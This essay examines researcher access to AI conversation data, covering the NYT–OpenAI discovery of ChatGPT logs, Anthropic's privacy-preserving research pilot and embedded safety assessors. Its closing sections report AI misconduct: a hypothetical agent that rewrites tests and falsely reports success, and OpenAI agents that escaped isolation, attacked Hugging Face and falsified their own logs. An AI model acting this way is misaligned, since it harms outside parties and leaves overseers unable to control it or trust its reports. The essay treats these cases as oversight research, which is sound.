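Data that fails a test may still be anonymous. The EDPB then looks at who might obtain the data and what means they are reasonably likely to use to identify someone. The midwife's colleagues would recognise her at once, while a researcher abroad, working in a secure environment without internet access, might have no realistic way to find her. The same message can therefore be anonymous for one holder and personal for another. A dataset is anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant, though not necessarily zero, for every person in it.

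The regulators advise against assuming that nobody would bother to identify people, since motives change and accidents happen. A contract that forbids re-identification can support technical barriers, but it is weaker than a legal ban because the parties can revise or ignore it. The regulators also expect AI agents to make re-identification quicker and cheaper. If an AI company gave researchers copies of chats under a licence, as SHRP 2 does with some of its driving records, the licence alone would not make the chats anonymous. The company could still share them for research under the GDPR's rules for personal data.

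### The demand for 20 million ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times got access to ChatGPT users' conversations through a court in New York, while researchers were asking AI companies for such data. The Times, other news organisations and a group of authors accuse OpenAI of infringing their copyright. The news organisations say, among other things, that ChatGPT repeats their articles word for word, and they wanted the conversations as evidence.

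The news organisations first had to stop OpenAI from deleting the evidence. In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, refused to make the company keep everything. The news organisations then argued that the number of deleted conversations was significant. In her *Order* (2025) of 13 May, Wang told OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, and to store them separately, until the court changed the order. This included chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete or that privacy laws might require it to delete.

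The two sides then negotiated over a sample. OpenAI holds tens of billions of conversations in compressed form and cannot search their text without decompressing them. The news organisations proposed a sample of 1.4 billion, and OpenAI offered 20 million. The news organisations asked the court for 120 million but eventually accepted OpenAI's figure. In August 2025 they chose the conversations themselves from a list of metadata. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the conversations were a random selection from December 2022 to November 2024, and that business, education and API customers were not affected.

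In October the two sides disagreed over whether the news organisations would receive the whole sample. OpenAI wanted to search it for conversations that mentioned or copied the news organisations' work and hand over only those. The news organisations estimated that these made up 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. Software would label the rest by type of use, and the news organisations would receive only the labels.

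Wang rejected this. In her *Order* of 7 November 2025, she wrote that OpenAI had not explained why two protections were inadequate: its own "exhaustive de-identification" of the conversations and the protective order, which restricts what the parties may do with evidence. She also cited music publishers' California lawsuit against Anthropic, in which the judge had ordered the company to hand over a whole sample of five million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had volunteered that sample, so the California judge never had to weigh users' privacy.

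### OpenAI's objections and the judges' answers

OpenAI (2025) took its objection to a more senior judge, Sidney Stein. It argued that its software removes names, contact details and identifying numbers but is not designed to remove private information that doesn't identify anyone. Someone's medical history, source code or trading strategy would stay in the text. The users were not part of the case and had no chance to object.

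OpenAI also accused the court of a double standard. In an *Opinion & Order* (2025), Wang did not require the Times to hand over its own chat logs from a tool called ChatExplorer. The Times had argued that those logs could expose its reporters' confidential work, and OpenAI argued that ChatGPT users' chats deserved no less protection.

OpenAI relied most heavily on a wiretap case in which an appeals court had blocked the wholesale disclosure of thousands of recorded phone calls. The court held that a protective order was not enough because the opposing party would still hear the irrelevant calls.

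Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) summarises his reasons. ChatGPT's users had given OpenAI their words voluntarily, unlike people who are wiretapped without their knowledge, and nobody disputed that OpenAI could lawfully keep those words. Conversations unrelated to news were also relevant because they might support OpenAI's fair use defence, which relies partly on showing that people mostly use ChatGPT for other things. No rule required Wang to choose the least intrusive option.

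The distinction from wiretaps is only partly convincing. It explains why OpenAI may hold the chats, but the people who typed them to a chatbot did not expect a newspaper's experts to read them. Wang also counted the reduction from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million as a safeguard, but as OpenAI pointed out, this does not protect the people whose conversations are in the sample.

However, the news organisations had good reason to want the whole sample, because if OpenAI ran the searches, they could not tell whether it had missed anything or try a different method. Researchers who send questions to an AI company and receive only aggregate output have the same problem.

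Stein decided only that Wang's rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, so his ruling is little evidence of whether the conversations are anonymous. Neither judge applied anything like the three European tests. The invented message from the midwife contains no name, phone number or address, so it could have gone to the news organisations' experts unchanged.

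### What the logs have shown so far

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million conversations, which had only recently come to light. The parties were to discuss privacy safeguards for them in a confidential meeting, according to Whitford and Rubenfeld's *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the conversations predate a filter OpenAI installed to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text. They could therefore show more copying than later ones.

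In July the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI. They accused the company of deleting conversation logs and concealing for two years that it had tools for searching ChatGPT's outputs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

In a brief of 23 October 2026, OpenAI said its expert had found 24 word-for-word reproductions in the 20 million conversations, or 1.2 per million, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). With so few cases, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.8 per million. A rate of 1.2 per million would still mean about 12,000 reproductions in every ten billion conversations, so either side can cite a figure that favours it. The 24 cases are consistent with the earlier estimate of 200 to 1,200, which covered any conversation related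 to the news organisations' work and not only exact copies.

OpenAI says that the news organisations' experts found similarly tiny rates. The public cannot check this because the full brief is sealed and the published version is redacted. At the start of November, the court had still not ruled on the main copyright questions, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

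The news organisations and authors have obtained the full text of 20 million conversations, while independent researchers have received only aggregate output from AI companies' private logs. The litigants' experts can read individual chats, choose their own search methods and challenge each other's counts. But they may use the logs only for the lawsuit, so an expert who noticed ChatGPT giving dangerous advice to distressed teenagers could not publish a paper about it.

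Researchers can't easily get logs the same way. The news organisations got them because the logs could help prove or disprove their legal claim, and a judge weighed users' privacy against the needs of that dispute. She had no reason to consider what the public might learn from the conversations.

### Google's search data and the rare query

The Digital Markets Act, an EU law that limits the power of the largest technology companies, requires Google to share search data with rival search engines. The data include what people typed, how Google ranked the results and which ones people clicked. Google must anonymise any personal data first. In July 2026 the European Commission decided how Google must do this for its rivals, including AI chatbots.

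Rare queries are the hardest to handle. A small search engine has plenty of its own click data for common queries such as "weather Madrid", but little or none for unusual ones, so data on unusual queries is much more useful to it. Those queries are also more likely to contain details that identify someone, as happened with AOL's users.

One safeguard is a minimum group size, such as the rule that at least 30 signed-in users must have entered a query before Google shares it. Suppose people make 100,000 searches. Twenty popular queries account for 40,000 of them, and the other 60,000 are all different. Under the rule, Google would share 40% of the searches but only 20 of the 60,020 distinct queries, or 0.03%. Google could truthfully say that it shares a large part of its traffic, even though a rival would receive almost none of the distinct queries.

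Another problem is that the rule hides a person who types something unusual but not someone many others search for, such as a crime victim whose neighbours all look up her name. Lowering the minimum to five users would release more queries but make both problems worse.

Facebook added random noise to protect its counts of shared links, but noise does little to protect the wording of a query. Google could instead release the parts of a query that many people have used. From the midwife's query, it might release "fewer night shifts" and "arthritis" but leave out the island and the school. A rival would learn something about how people phrase such requests, but not which page satisfied someone who typed the whole query.

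Researchers can be given rare records more easily than rivals can, because they can work in a secure environment, while a rival has to take the data away to build it into its product.

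## Anthropic's 2026 pilot with outside research groups

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups study private Claude conversations without reading any of them. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations per group, and the researchers received counts and short descriptions. Anthropic (2026) believes this was the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data.

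The Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford University studied how people work with Claude. The Human Information Processing Lab at the University of Oxford studied how people feel while using it, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much time Claude saves programmers.

### How Anthropic Insights works

Anthropic's staff built the tool, Anthropic Insights, for their own research and originally called it Clio. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works. Suppose a user writes, "My landlord, Mr Harris, won't return my £900 deposit on the flat in Leeds. Write him a firm letter." The tool would handle this conversation as follows.

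1. It draws a random sample of conversations from a set period, which may or may not include this one.
2. Claude reads each sampled conversation and answers the researchers' questions about it, with instructions to leave out anything private. Asked what the user wants, it might answer "help recovering a rental deposit". Other questions offer fixed choices or a scale, and ordinary software works out simple facts such as the number of messages.
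3. Software converts each open-ended answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers with similar numbers. The tenant's answer would probably join others about disputes with landlords.
4. Claude reads a sample of the answers in each group and writes a title and a short description.
5. The tool drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. A model then rates the remaining descriptions for privacy, and the tool removes any that could identify a person or a small organisation.
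6. In the pilot, Anthropic's staff also read every description before passing it on.

A researcher might see "Help tenants in disputes with landlords: 640 conversations" and a breakdown of Claude's answers to the other questions for those conversations. She would not see details from individual conversations, such as the name Mr Harris, the sum of £900 or the city of Leeds.

### What the 2024 tests covered

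Tamkin and colleagues tested the tool on real conversations and on ones that Claude had made up.

| What they tested | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's summaries | 200 real conversations | 96% accurate |
| Titles of groups | 183 groups of real conversations | 97% accurate |
| Sorting by topic | 19,476 invented conversations on 20 ordinary topics | 94% correct |
| Sorting by topic | 19,488 invented conversations on 18 harmful or unethical topics | 84% correct |
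| Private information | 5,000 real conversations | In about 10% of conversations, 1.5% of summaries and no group descriptions |

The 94% accuracy on invented conversations is far better than the 5% expected from guessing, but real conversations are harder to sort. Anthropic estimates that about a tenth of Claude chats cover several topics, and the tool puts each chat in only one group. The privacy result also depends on a model's judgment, although that model correctly judged 98% of a separate set of 1,237 test examples.

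These tests mostly concerned topics. It is easier to tell that a conversation is about tax than that Claude flattered the user or that the user was frustrated. In 2024, Anthropic did not validate questions about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, and it warns people not to cite the published accuracy figures to support results from such questions. Oxford's questions and many of Stanford's were of this kind.

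In the closest thing to such a test, people and Claude rated the same 200 conversations for harmfulness. The rank correlation between their ratings was 0.84, so they largely agreed about which conversations were worse, but they could still have disagreed about how many were harmful.

### From proposal to results

The partnerships began in February 2026. Each group submitted a proposal and a list of questions, and Anthropic's Societal Impacts team helped put the questions in a form the tool could use. The team then ran them on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, so the groups could compare Claude's answers with the text. The groups could then revise their questions once more. Anthropic's legal and privacy staff reviewed the revised questions before the team ran them on Claude data.

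Stanford's and Oxford's samples came from the Claude chatbot, and METR's came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. All three dated from April and May 2026 and covered only the Free, Pro and Max plans for individuals, not Team, Enterprise or API customers. METR's sample was further limited to people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

The contracts allowed Anthropic to review the research for users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The partners had about 60 days to analyse their results and share a first write-up. Anthropic asked for some corrections to how the partners described its tool, and says that the findings and conclusions are the researchers' own.

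Before handing over the results, staff redacted or removed some of the open-ended groups.

| Partner | Share of groups affected | Share of conversations in those groups |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Oxford's figures leave out one question whose results Anthropic removed entirely. In Stanford's case, the affected groups were more than twice the average size.

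Anthropic and the Stanford paper describe these removals differently. Anthropic says it shared most of the groups that described misuse and redacted only those that described how users had got around its safeguards. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale*, the Stanford paper, says Anthropic removed conversations that did not comply with its usage policies, which would be a much broader exclusion. The difference matters to anyone using these results to study misuse. Anthropic's account is more likely to be accurate because it is more detailed. Anthropic has also published the results exactly as the partners received them, so readers can check whether they include groups that describe misuse.

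### What Stanford found

The Stanford team studied 249,834 conversations from 25 April to 9 May 2026. Claude sorted the tasks into four levels, based on how hard a mistake would be to undo, how much damage it could do and who would see the result. It rated 20% "ephemeral", 24% "operational", 44% "consequential" and 12% "high-stakes".

Consequential or high-stakes work, the top two levels, made up 56% of the conversations that Claude could assess. That figure excludes the 34% of all conversations that involved no task with clear stakes, so the share of all conversations was about 37% (56% of 66%). Anthropic's announcement overstates the result as "over half of Claude conversations".

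A second question supports this reading. When asked separately whether each conversation involved a high-stakes task, Claude said yes for 7.8% of them, which is almost exactly 12% of 66%. The match helps confirm what the percentages refer to, but it is weak evidence that the labels are right, since the two questions were worded very similarly.

"Consequential" also covers more than the word suggests. In the WildChat examples the researchers published, one "consequential" task is a speech for a school politics presentation. It qualifies because other people would hear it, the subject was politically sensitive and it could affect the student's mark. This example may not be typical, since coursework had the lowest average stakes of the nine subject areas. Legal and financial guidance had the highest, with about 24% of its tasks rated high-stakes.

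The team also reports that people led the work in 72% of conversations, while Claude did all or nearly all of it in 18%. The 72% figure may partly reflect the wording of the question. The option is named "human leads, AI assists", but its definition is only that the AI "requires human input to successfully complete the task". That could describe a user who uploads a document, answers one question from Claude and accepts whatever it produces.

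Claude found friction in 49.7% of conversations. Friction meant any misunderstanding, wrong answer, disappointed expectation or repeated need for clarification, so the figure includes conversations where the user just forgot to say how long an essay should be. The researchers argue that friction is often useful because it makes people clarify what they want.

Some of the other findings go beyond the usual breakdown of conversations by topic. Conversations about high-stakes tasks were nearly twice as long as those about ephemeral ones, and users in them were less likely to accept Claude's first answer unchanged. People in countries that scored higher on an index of readiness for AI more often asked Claude to explain its output, but Claude did about as much teaching in countries that scored lower. This comparison covers only 19 countries, and the index measures governments' readiness, not users'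 skill.

### Early results from Oxford and METR

Oxford and METR have released only early results. Oxford found that users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. Eccentric behaviour from Claude was associated with more intellectual engagement. The relationships between states such as absorption, frustration and enjoyment resembled those in a separate study of people browsing the internet.

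These are correlations, and Claude may be warmer with people who are already cheerful. Claude also judged both sides of each conversation. If it infers from a friendly exchange that both parties were in a good mood, that could explain part of the correlation. Asking a random sample of users how they felt would be a better test, but the pilot gave researchers no contact with users.

METR is measuring how much time Claude Code saves. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), which preceded the pilot's results, uses a simple ratio:

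time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ estimated time with AI

For the pilot, METR compared how long tasks took with different Claude models to Claude's guesses about how long they would have taken without AI. A task that takes one hour with AI and would take three hours without it has a time-savings factor of 3. Anthropic chose a period that included the release of a new model so that METR could compare use before and after. The early results suggest that newer models save significantly more time.

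METR also compared Claude's guesses with known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found a correlation. This makes it more likely that Claude can tell long tasks from short ones, but its guesses could still be consistently too high. If it always guessed double the true time, the correlation would be perfect and every time savings factor would be twice what it should be. A constant error like this would matter less when comparing two models, because it would inflate both factors equally. However, people may give a new model harder tasks, which would weaken that comparison.

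### How far to trust Claude's answers

None of the partners could check Claude's answers against the Claude conversations themselves. They had to find out on WildChat whether their questions worked.

For each question, the Stanford team labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with those from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. At first, the labels matched 56% of the time. The researchers then reworded the questions until agreement reached 100% on the same ten conversations.

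The final 100% is poor evidence of accuracy, because the team had adjusted the questions to fit those conversations. A fair test would have used more than ten conversations, all of them new. If Claude answers a question correctly 74% of the time, it will get all ten right about one time in twenty. The team also ran its questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations, but this tested whether the answers were spread across the available options, not whether they were correct.

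WildChat also contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic does. Anthropic found that some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading groups on Claude conversations. Its own researchers deal with such problems by rewording their questions many times over several weeks, but the partners could not do this because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. Anthropic removed all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that poor wording had made the descriptions misleading.

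A question that requires an answer for every conversation is especially risky. In an example from Anthropic's guidance, a researcher asks how each user feels about running. Claude might decide that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running because reading is sedentary. Similarly, if a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation and doesn't allow "nothing" as an answer, Claude will find a fault in all of them.

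The descriptions also tend to make things sound worse than they are. The tool's instructions slightly favour groups that clearly describe harmful behaviour, which helps Anthropic notice abuse. As a result, ordinary legal guidance may appear under the label "uncredentialed legal advice". The sizes of open-ended groups are unreliable too, since running the tool twice on the same data produces different groups.

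For these reasons, Anthropic warns against using open-ended groups to estimate how common a harm is. It recommends fixed-choice questions for counting and open-ended groups for learning what each category contains. Stanford's figures of 56%, 72% and 49.7% are consistent with this advice because they all come from fixed-choice or yes/no questions. But the team used the sizes of open-ended groups to estimate where friction comes from, tracing 38.6% of cases to the model, 19.4% to the user and 42.0% to both.

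Fixed choices do not solve the problem for rare harms. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains a certain kind of dangerous advice, and Claude catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. In a sample of 250,000, it would correctly flag about 238 conversations and wrongly flag about 2,500. The researcher would report a rate of 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and could not find the error without reading some of the flagged conversations.

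Anthropic could measure such errors without showing outsiders any text. In its 2024 tests, people compared real conversations with Claude's summaries. If authorised staff did the same for a few hundred conversations per question, the partners could publish an error rate and correct their percentages.

Another option is to compare Claude's answers with records that don't depend on its judgment. In its own study of Claude Code, Anthropic took sessions that a model had labelled as creating or changing code and checked them against automatic logs of code changes. More than 90% matched. Logs don't record whether a user felt lonely, so this method works better for coding agents than for Oxford's questions.

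The pilot did not address two of the three test questions set out at the start. Researchers could not follow users over months, because each study used separate conversations from a single short period. METR's sample contained a coding agent's work, but METR asked about time saved, not how often the agent went beyond its instructions. The tool may be poorly suited to that question anyway. Tamkin and colleagues note that it cannot pick out rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse, because it identifies patterns across many conversations.

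### The threat model and the privacy audit

A threat model is a written account of what an attacker might want, know and be able to do. Anthropic wrote one for the data it releases and lists four harms it wants to prevent:

- linking a named person to something they discussed with Claude;
- learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person;
- learning something sensitive about the members of a small, identifiable group, such as one local congregation;
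- exposing an identifiable organisation's private plans.

The imagined attacker is a competent outsider who has the published results, any other public information and the most capable AI models. The attacker also knows how the tool works and which questions the researchers asked. This is a sensible starting point because a system that depends on keeping its design secret can fail once the design is known.

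Anthropic does not count it as a privacy harm if a study reveals something embarrassing about how people use Claude in general. Its example is a large group of users who want advice on cheating on their partners. This helps researchers because the company cannot cite privacy as a reason to hide such a finding.

The threat model also covers the recovery of suppressed counts. In the earlier table of 100 conversations, a reader could subtract the 70% and 29% shown from 100% and find that the hidden row held one conversation. That would not reveal who was frustrated. But if the group concerned personal bankruptcy and the three rows were countries, with Iceland hidden, the same subtraction would show that one conversation about bankruptcy came from Iceland during a particular fortnight. An Icelander who knew that a neighbour used Claude and was short of money might suspect that the conversation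 was hers, but could not be sure, because the tool samples only some conversations and may not have included hers.

Anthropic could prevent the subtraction by hiding a second row. If it also hid the 29%, readers would know only that the two hidden rows contained 30 conversations in total. But the researcher would lose a figure that was safe to publish, and a study with thousands of small tables would lose many such figures.

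Anthropic gave the threat model and the groups it planned to publish to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London. The lab had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with more available on offer, to try to identify users or break the threat model in some other way. It did neither, but it linked one group to a popular open-source software project because the group's description contained distinctive phrases from the project's own text. This exposed no person or organisation, but a private tool could leak in the same way if enough unrelated people used it. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially, which will also hide more of the unusual uses that researchers may want to study.

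The audit tested whether someone could identify users from finished results. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) studied a different danger, in which an attacker adds conversations to the data so that the tool's descriptions reveal something about another user. It tested the attack on a local copy of Anthropic's system, not the system itself, using invented medical conversations mixed with real ones from WildChat.

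With Claude models running the tool, an attacker who already knew the target's age, gender and five symptoms could extract the target's illness in about a quarter of cases when the tool analysed 1,000 conversations. The success rate fell to 8% at 10,000 conversations and 2% at 100,000. The model that rates descriptions for privacy did not flag any of the leaks.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical because it publishes the sampling period only after a study ends, the added conversations would have to appear in a random sample of a very large amount of traffic, and staff read every description. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. Anthropic's threat model covers an outsider who plants conversations and a researcher who designs a malicious study, but not one person who does both.

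The pilot probably posed very little risk to users. Each sample had about 250,000 conversations, Anthropic knew all three partners, and Annamalai and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might have to add millions of conversations. Their experiment also did not include human reviewers like Anthropic's. But the risk will grow as Anthropic admits more researchers whom it knows less well.

*Urania* (2025) describes a similar tool that uses differential privacy, the mathematical protection Facebook applied to its data on shared links. Its guarantee doesn't depend on a model following instructions to leave out private details. Annamalai and colleagues found that it made their attack much less reliable, even at settings too weak for most real uses. But it gives a less complete picture of what people talk about. Tamkin and colleagues had decided against such a guarantee for Clio because it is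 hard to apply to detailed written descriptions.

### How independent the partners were

The partners chose what to study, and their contracts left them free to publish findings that Anthropic would dislike. Anthropic told them its reason for each group it altered or removed. It also published the results files, so other researchers could redo the analysis and reach different conclusions.

Anthropic chose the partners, ran the queries, paid for the runs and decided what to share. It wanted groups with expertise it lacked, and picked ones it already knew and trusted to handle the problems of a pilot. That was reasonable for a trial, but it left out critics who had no such relationship. METR also has staff working inside Anthropic as outside assessors, so it relies on the company's cooperation for more than this study. The academics who worked with Meta on the 2020 election studies had a similar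 "independence by permission".

The right to review accuracy is the easiest for a company to abuse, because it could call an unwelcome conclusion inaccurate. Anthropic says it requested corrections only to descriptions of its tool. It was probably also justified in removing Oxford's faulty question to avoid misleading results, but Oxford could not read the conversations to check whether the results were misleading. The partners also could not confirm that their samples were complete, the same problem researchers had with Facebook's links data.

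The Societal Impacts team made the final decision on what to share. Its members are researchers, so they may care more about publishing a surprising result than a company's lawyers would, but they are still Anthropic employees.

So far, nothing has tested Anthropic's promise to accept unfavourable findings. Stanford's main findings, that people stay in charge and that friction is often productive, are fairly favourable to the company. There is no sign that Anthropic steered the researchers towards them, and it says it did not judge proposals by whether the results would make it look good. A study of how often Claude encourages delusions or gives dangerous medical advice would be a harder test, particularly if it found that Claude often does so.

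Anthropic has invited other researchers to register their interest, but says it will expand slowly. Staff time is likely to be a bigger obstacle than computing costs. People helped to design every study and read every description, and Anthropic found the pilot slow and labour-intensive with only three partners. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running one question on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so Stanford's 17 questions on 250,000 conversations would have cost roughly $2,000 at 2024 prices.

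## Outside assessors working inside AI companies

Usage statistics rarely reveal that an AI agent did something it shouldn't have. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a program that keeps failing its tests. The agent rewrites the tests so that the program passes, then reports that everything works. A tool like Anthropic Insights would probably group the session with other bug fixes and classify the user as satisfied.

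A researcher would need the agent's action log and instructions to spot this. The model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, might show why the agent did it. Only staff could answer some questions, such as whether anyone had seen this behaviour before. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting small teams of embedded assessors see this kind of material.

These teams mostly study agents that the companies are training, testing or using themselves, rather than agents that customers use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for studying internal use because companies use new models internally long before releasing them, and some of the worst failures may happen in that period. The danger depends partly on company procedures, such as whether monitoring software covers every agent. Internal use is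 also easier to open to outsiders, because no business customer controls the logs.

METR had already tried a version of this for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought.

### The agreements of autumn 2026

Both programmes came after OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman then made a similar promise.

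Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

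A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo studies whether models secretly work against their developers. Transluce is a non-profit that investigates how models behave, and Goodfire analyses models' inner workings. The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with two of those at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
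|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Employee-like, with internal tools | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |
| Publication | Results of its risk assessments | Two reports | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
| What the company can remove | Narrow redactions | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

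Apollo's terms come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Transluce sets out its own terms in detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs but does not otherwise pay it, and OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

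METR's main task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for successful attempts. METR will set its own priorities within the agreed access. It had already tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) that reinforcement learning runs were unmonitored when the test began. OpenAI says it now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

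Goodfire's work is less like an independent assessment. It is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the work looks much like contract work.

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*) reports that the company wants time to fix problems first. A delay is reasonable for a security hole that others could exploit, but less reasonable for a finding that the company's monitoring missed something months earlier.

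### How much the assessors can see and publish

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have narrow scopes and no access to Slack, where OpenAI's staff message one another. She also says only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

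Apollo may talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Still, an engineer who thinks her managers are hiding a problem is unlikely to tell Apollo if they will hear about the conversation first.

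The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may matter even more for Transluce. An unreleased model took part in the Hugging Face attack, so an investigator bound by Transluce's terms could not have told the public what that model did. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can also hear disputes over access and redactions. It is independent of OpenAI's management but is part of the organisation under assessment.

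METR's first reports from Anthropic show how much redaction can remove. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It published a week after the work ended.

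METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. The agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information, which is hard to call narrow. However, the work began two months before the October announcement and may have been done under different terms.

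METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that redactions had affected the evidence, and list important evidence it could not discuss. It also disagreed publicly with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR accepted that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers get a second opinion from people who have seen the evidence, but they can't check much of that evidence themselves.

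### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei cited banking as a precedent for his pledge, and Anthropic likens METR's team to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. American law lets examiners inspect all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and regulators can then issue orders and fines. METR has only the access Anthropic agreed to give it and cannot make Anthropic change anything.

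Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. He also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it assesses. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to AI company staff, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those staff. Gyges wrote before Anthropic announced the terms, but they do not resolve his objection about authority.

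Bank examiners' influence also depends on how regulators choose to use their powers. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that American regulators have made it harder to issue and escalate criticism of banks, and that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants them to reverse this. A regulator can restore its own powers, but METR would have to persuade Anthropic to grant them.

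Assessors can publish, which gives them one advantage over bank examiners. Examiners' reports are normally confidential to the regulator and the bank. *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* (Sanneh, 2026) describes plans to restrict how regulators send and store the most sensitive records, partly by reviewing them at the bank. An AI regulator modelled on bank supervision could therefore force companies to fix problems and still leave independent researchers with little to study.

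### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The July attack began during a test of how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some found a way to communicate, and hundreds went on to attack Hugging Face.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mainly covers 7 to 13 July. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and raw reasoning. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit.

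The team found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, and were looking for a way to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined anyway.

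A log of the attack could not have established those motives by itself. If OpenAI had published only its own account, outsiders would have had to accept its reading of the agents' reasoning. METR read that reasoning and drew its own conclusions. The two accounts aren't fully independent, though, because OpenAI drew on METR's investigation for its own report, which came out the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR did not see OpenAI's report beforehand or check its claims.

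METR also found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes it saw were small, but they mean that researchers who study agents through their logs can't assume the logs are accurate.

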